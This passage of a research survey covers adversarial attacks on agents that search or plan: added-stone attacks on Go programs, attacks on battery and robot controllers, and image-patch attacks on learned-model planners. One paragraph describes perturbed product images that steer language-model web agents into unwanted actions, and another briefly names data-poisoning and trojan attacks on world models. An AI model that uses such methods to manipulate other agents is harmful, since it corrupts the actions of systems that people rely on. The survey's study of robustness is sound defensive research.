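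The second term makes the search start with moves that the network rates as probable. Suppose values run from −1 to 1, $c$ is 1, and there are only two moves. The first has an average value of 0.2. The second is better, but the search has not tried it yet and counts its value as 0. The search tries the second move after 17 simulations if the network gives it a probability of 0.1, but only after about 580 if the probability is 0.01. A perturbation that lowers the network's probability for the best move can therefore keep a short search from trying it.

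The final move has no useful derivative with respect to the board, because the attacker can add only whole stones, every step of a simulation takes a maximum, and the final choice compares whole-number counts. The network is differentiable, but its gradient describes only a single evaluation, not the outcome of the search.

### Adding meaningless stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, attacked Go programs without using gradients. They took positions from recorded games and added one stone, or one stone of each colour, where this would not change the result. They then checked whether the program played a losing move.

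An added stone can change who is winning, in which case a different move may be correct. To rule this out, the researchers used a stronger player as an examiner: KataGo, the strongest program in the study, with 800 simulations per position. Let $V(s)$ be the examiner's estimate of the current player's chance of winning. An altered position $s'$ counts as equivalent if the same player is to move and

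$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le 0.1 .$$

When the attack adds two stones, each must also pass this test on its own. Both must lie in territory that one player already controls, where people can easily see that they are pointless. KataGo was both the examiner and one of the victims, so the added stones might distort its estimates. To address this, the researchers also had it evaluate the best move from the original position, and kept the higher of the two estimates.

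Several moves can be equally good, so a changed move is not enough for success. Let $Q(s,a)$ now be the examiner's estimate after move $a$, and let $a_0$ and $a'$ be the victim's moves on the original and altered boards. The main test is

$$|Q(s,a_0)-V(s)|\le 0.15\quad\text{and}\quad |Q(s',a')-V(s')|\ge 0.5 .$$

A policy attack, as Lan and colleagues define it, succeeds if a change to the board makes the victim switch to a much worse move, such as one that cuts its chance of winning from 90% to 35%. The original move must still be good on the altered board, and the new move must be bad on the original one, so that a person can check the mistake by comparing the two moves. Lan and colleagues also ran value attacks, which succeed if the victim's estimate of its chances becomes wrong by at least 0.5.

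An average game offers about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the examiner to judge. For value attacks, if the victim's estimate $v(s')$ is at least 0.5 away from $V(s')$, and $V(s')$ is within 0.1 of $V(s)$, then $v(s')$ is at least 0.4 away from $V(s)$. The examiner has already computed $V(s)$, so the attacker can discard any candidate whose $v(s')$ is less than 0.4 away from it without running the examiner again. This filter removed more than 99% of candidates. For policy attacks, the attacker first checks whether the new move would also lose on the original board.

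Without search, policy attacks with up to two stones succeeded in 92–97% of games against the networks of four Go programs. To measure the effect of search, the researchers attacked KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table gives the percentage of games in which the attack succeeded.

| Simulations | Policy attack, one stone | Policy attack, two stones | Value attack, one stone | Value attack, two stones |
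|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 95 |
| 10 | 95 | 100 | 89 | 95 |
| 25 | 79 | 100 | 84 | 89 |
| 50 | 21 | 68 | 53 | 58 |

At 50 simulations, one stone still produced a losing move in 4 of the 19 games, and two stones did so in 13. (The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves, but the detailed results give that figure for value attacks.) A very short search didn't help, since one-stone policy attacks succeeded more often at 5 and 10 simulations than at one, though only by two or three games. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the search having too few simulations to recover from the network's bad outputs.

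Search also made the attack require much more computation. The two-stone policy attack consulted the examiner about 900 times per game against the network alone, but about 42,000 times against search with 50 simulations, which required more than 33 million simulations by the examiner.

In these success rates, a game counts as a success if the attack works at any position in it. A game has about 300 positions, so the chance of causing a mistake at a given moment is probably much lower. The attack also exploits the fact that the networks' input includes recent moves as well as the current board, by entering its stones as the latest moves. When the researchers averaged the network's output over two orderings of the moves, the success rate of one-stone policy attacks on KataGo's network fell from 84% to 58%, and that of two-stone attacks fell from 100% to 89%.

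Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after longer thought. They recognised all of the losing moves made by networks without search as mistakes, but only 70% of those made with search. Programs that look ahead tend to avoid obvious blunders, so their remaining errors are subtler. For the 30% that the players did not recognise, the only evidence of a mistake is the examiner's judgement.

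Some chess positions can reveal evaluation errors without an examiner. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the result under the rules, so the evaluation shouldn't change either. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this to test Leela Chess Zero, which also uses tree search. On a scale from −1 to 1, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 for 0.09% of random positions. Across the paper's tests, eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistencies only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient, found up to nine times as many inconsistencies as random sampling. Like the errors in the value attacks, these are evaluation errors, and most don't necessarily change the move.

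More search also gave KataGo only partial protection against a different kind of attacker, an opponent that plays legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), this attacker still won some games when KataGo used a million simulations per move.

### What a named move would require

Lan and colleagues' policy attack is untargeted. It succeeds when the policy chooses any move that lowers the winning probability by at least half a point. They did not test a targeted version, so the following is an analysis of how one might work.

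A targeted attack could use the same test for equivalence but would succeed only if the victim played the attacker's chosen move $t$. With 600,000 altered positions over about 300 moves, each position has roughly 2,000 alternatives, so the attacker could run the victim on all of them and find every move that the permitted stones can produce. At 50 simulations each, that takes about 100,000 network evaluations. Many of the 2,000 boards would probably lead to the same few moves, making most other targets unreachable.

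An attacker who wants any losing move may only have to hide the good ones. To force move $t$, the attacker also has to make the search try $t$ more often than any other move. This should be harder when the harm from $t$ appears soon after it is played. If the opponent can capture a large group on the next turn, a few simulations may reveal the capture and lower the move's average value. If the punishment comes 20 moves later, the search has to rely on the network's estimates, which the added stones may have distorted. Search offers little protection against a target that is about as good as the original move. In the human checks, the mistakes that survived search were harder to recognise, which fits this account but doesn't test it.

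*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah et al., 2024) tests targeted attacks on web agents, including one that searches before acting. The agents were built on language models and given tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. The attacker could alter one product image, by up to 16/256 per pixel value, to make the agent take a specific action, such as adding that product to the cart. In the tree-search agent, a language model proposes actions and a value function helps choose among them. Attacking the value function as well raised the attack's success rate by a relative 20%. In another agent, which reviews its own attempts, an evaluator that was not attacked reduced the attack's success rate by 23%. An extra evaluation step can therefore block a targeted attack, but it also gives the attacker another component to fool.

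### Controllers that optimise a plan

At each step, a model predictive controller uses a model of the system to find the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, carries out the first action, and plans again. Unlike tree search, this planning can have a useful derivative.

Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, studied a controller that runs a battery using forecasts of electricity demand. The attacker knows the controller's model and costs, and alters the forecast. In the simplest version, the model is linear, the cost is quadratic and the actions have no limits. The best plan is then a linear function of the forecast. If $S$ is the true demand over the planning period and $\hat S$ the false forecast, the extra cost is

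$$\Delta J=(\hat S-S)^\top\Psi\,(\hat S-S),$$

where the matrix $\Psi$ depends only on the controller's model and costs. With an L2 budget $\varepsilon$, the most damaging perturbation is $\pm\varepsilon v_1$ and costs $\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Psi$ and $v_1$ its eigenvector of length 1. The attacker can compute this perturbation without knowing the true demand or the battery's charge.

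For example, suppose demand is $S$, the battery supplies $u$, and the cost is $(S-u)^2+u^2$. The best choice is $u=S/2$. If the attacker adds $e$ to the forecast, the battery supplies $e/2$ more and the cost rises by $e^2/2$. The derivative of the cost is zero at the true forecast, so a first-order attack on the cost has no gradient to follow there. The derivative of the action is ½, so a targeted attacker can make the battery supply 0.05 more by adding 0.1 to the forecast. Li and colleagues attacked costs and constraints, not named actions. $+v_1$ and $-v_1$ are equally good for an attack on cost, but they push the plan in opposite directions, so a targeted attacker would have to choose the correct sign.

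When the actions have limits, the controller usually must compute its plan numerically. If the problem is convex, meaning that every local optimum is a global one, software can often still differentiate the solution with respect to the forecast. The attacker then takes a step along that gradient to raise, for example, the largest action or the total energy used. This fails where the gradient is zero, which can happen when a battery is already charging at its maximum rate, because a small change in the forecast may not affect it. On real demand data, the attacks raised the control cost by 8,500% and the constrained energy use by 13%.

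An attacker can target a predictive controller without using its derivative. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to make four-legged robots fall. They mostly attacked neural policies, but also a predictive controller for the Unitree A1 robot in simulation. The attacker could falsify the robot's measured orientation by up to 3° and alter the commanded speed by up to 0.5 metres per second. It gained reward for tilting and shaking the robot and for overloading its joints, and lost reward for every step the robot stayed up.

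The attack made the robot fall, but the paper shows this in pictures and gives no success rate. The controller was also convex, so the two studies differ in how the attacker searched, not in whether the plan could be differentiated. A learned attack is useful here because a fall depends on many steps of contact with the ground. It is unclear how much the false orientation contributed. Against one of the neural policies, neither false orientation nor false commands worked alone within these limits, but the two together did.

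Shi and colleagues targeted kinds of failure rather than specific actions. In tests on a neural policy, they could change the attacker's rewards to make the robot's body and leg collide or overload a knee motor, instead of causing a fall. An attacker that only minimised the policy's own reward made the robot walk badly but did not make it fall.

### Planning with a learned model

Since 2025, researchers have turned to planners that learn their model of the world from data. One example, TD-MPC2, controls simulated robots. It samples and refines action sequences, much as Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack did, and predicts their outcomes with its learned model. Choosing the best sequences blocks the gradient, as in tree search, but the predicted score of any one sequence still varies smoothly with the camera image.

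In *TRAP*, Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) used those scores and full access to the model to compute a fixed image patch. They call the attack a backdoor, but it leaves the victim unchanged. The patch is meant to change the order of the plans, because lowering every score equally has no effect. If three plans score 10, 8 and 5, subtracting 3 from each leaves the first on top, but subtracting 3 from only the first puts the second on top. The training objective lowers the scores of the highest-scoring steps within each plan. This does not guarantee a new order, but they report that the order changed substantially. The table gives TD-MPC2's average returns.

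| Task | No attack | TRAP | Fall under TRAP | Fall under a random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 635 | 10 | 98.4% | 9.3% |
| Hopper, hopping | 304 | 0 | 99.8% | 51.2% |
| Walker, walking | 951 | 73 | 92.4% | 1.9% |

This is an untargeted attack on the return. Duan and colleagues did not try a targeted version, which would have to make some plan that starts with the target action outscore every plan that starts with a different action.

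They also attacked DreamerV3, which uses imagined futures in training but acts through a policy network without searching. Its return fell by only 23% on the cheetah task and 19% on the walker task. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a different gradient attack and lowered DreamerV3's return on the walker task by a similar 26%. Planning at each step did not protect TD-MPC2 in these tests. But in *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for the strongest of several untargeted attacks and found little difference between the two systems. On simulated robot tasks, the normalised fall in reward was 0.62 for TD-MPC2 and 0.68 for DreamerV3, though DreamerV3 faced twice as many tasks.

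Two other studies attack such planners by interfering with training. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) corrupts the training data, and *TrojanWorld* (2026) alters the world model so that a trigger makes TD-MPC2 take a target action.

Even without an attacker, a longer search can lead to worse plans if it finds ones that look good only because the learned model is wrong. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) had a planner guide an agent through a door between two rooms, and tested its plan after every round of search. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14–68% of the problems solved earlier in the search, compared with at most 8% in the other six.

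Tian and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, then penalising plans whose actions did not match. Success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%. The penalty depends on a mismatch between a plan's actions and its predicted states, so it might miss an attack that makes the planner start from a false but consistent picture of the world.
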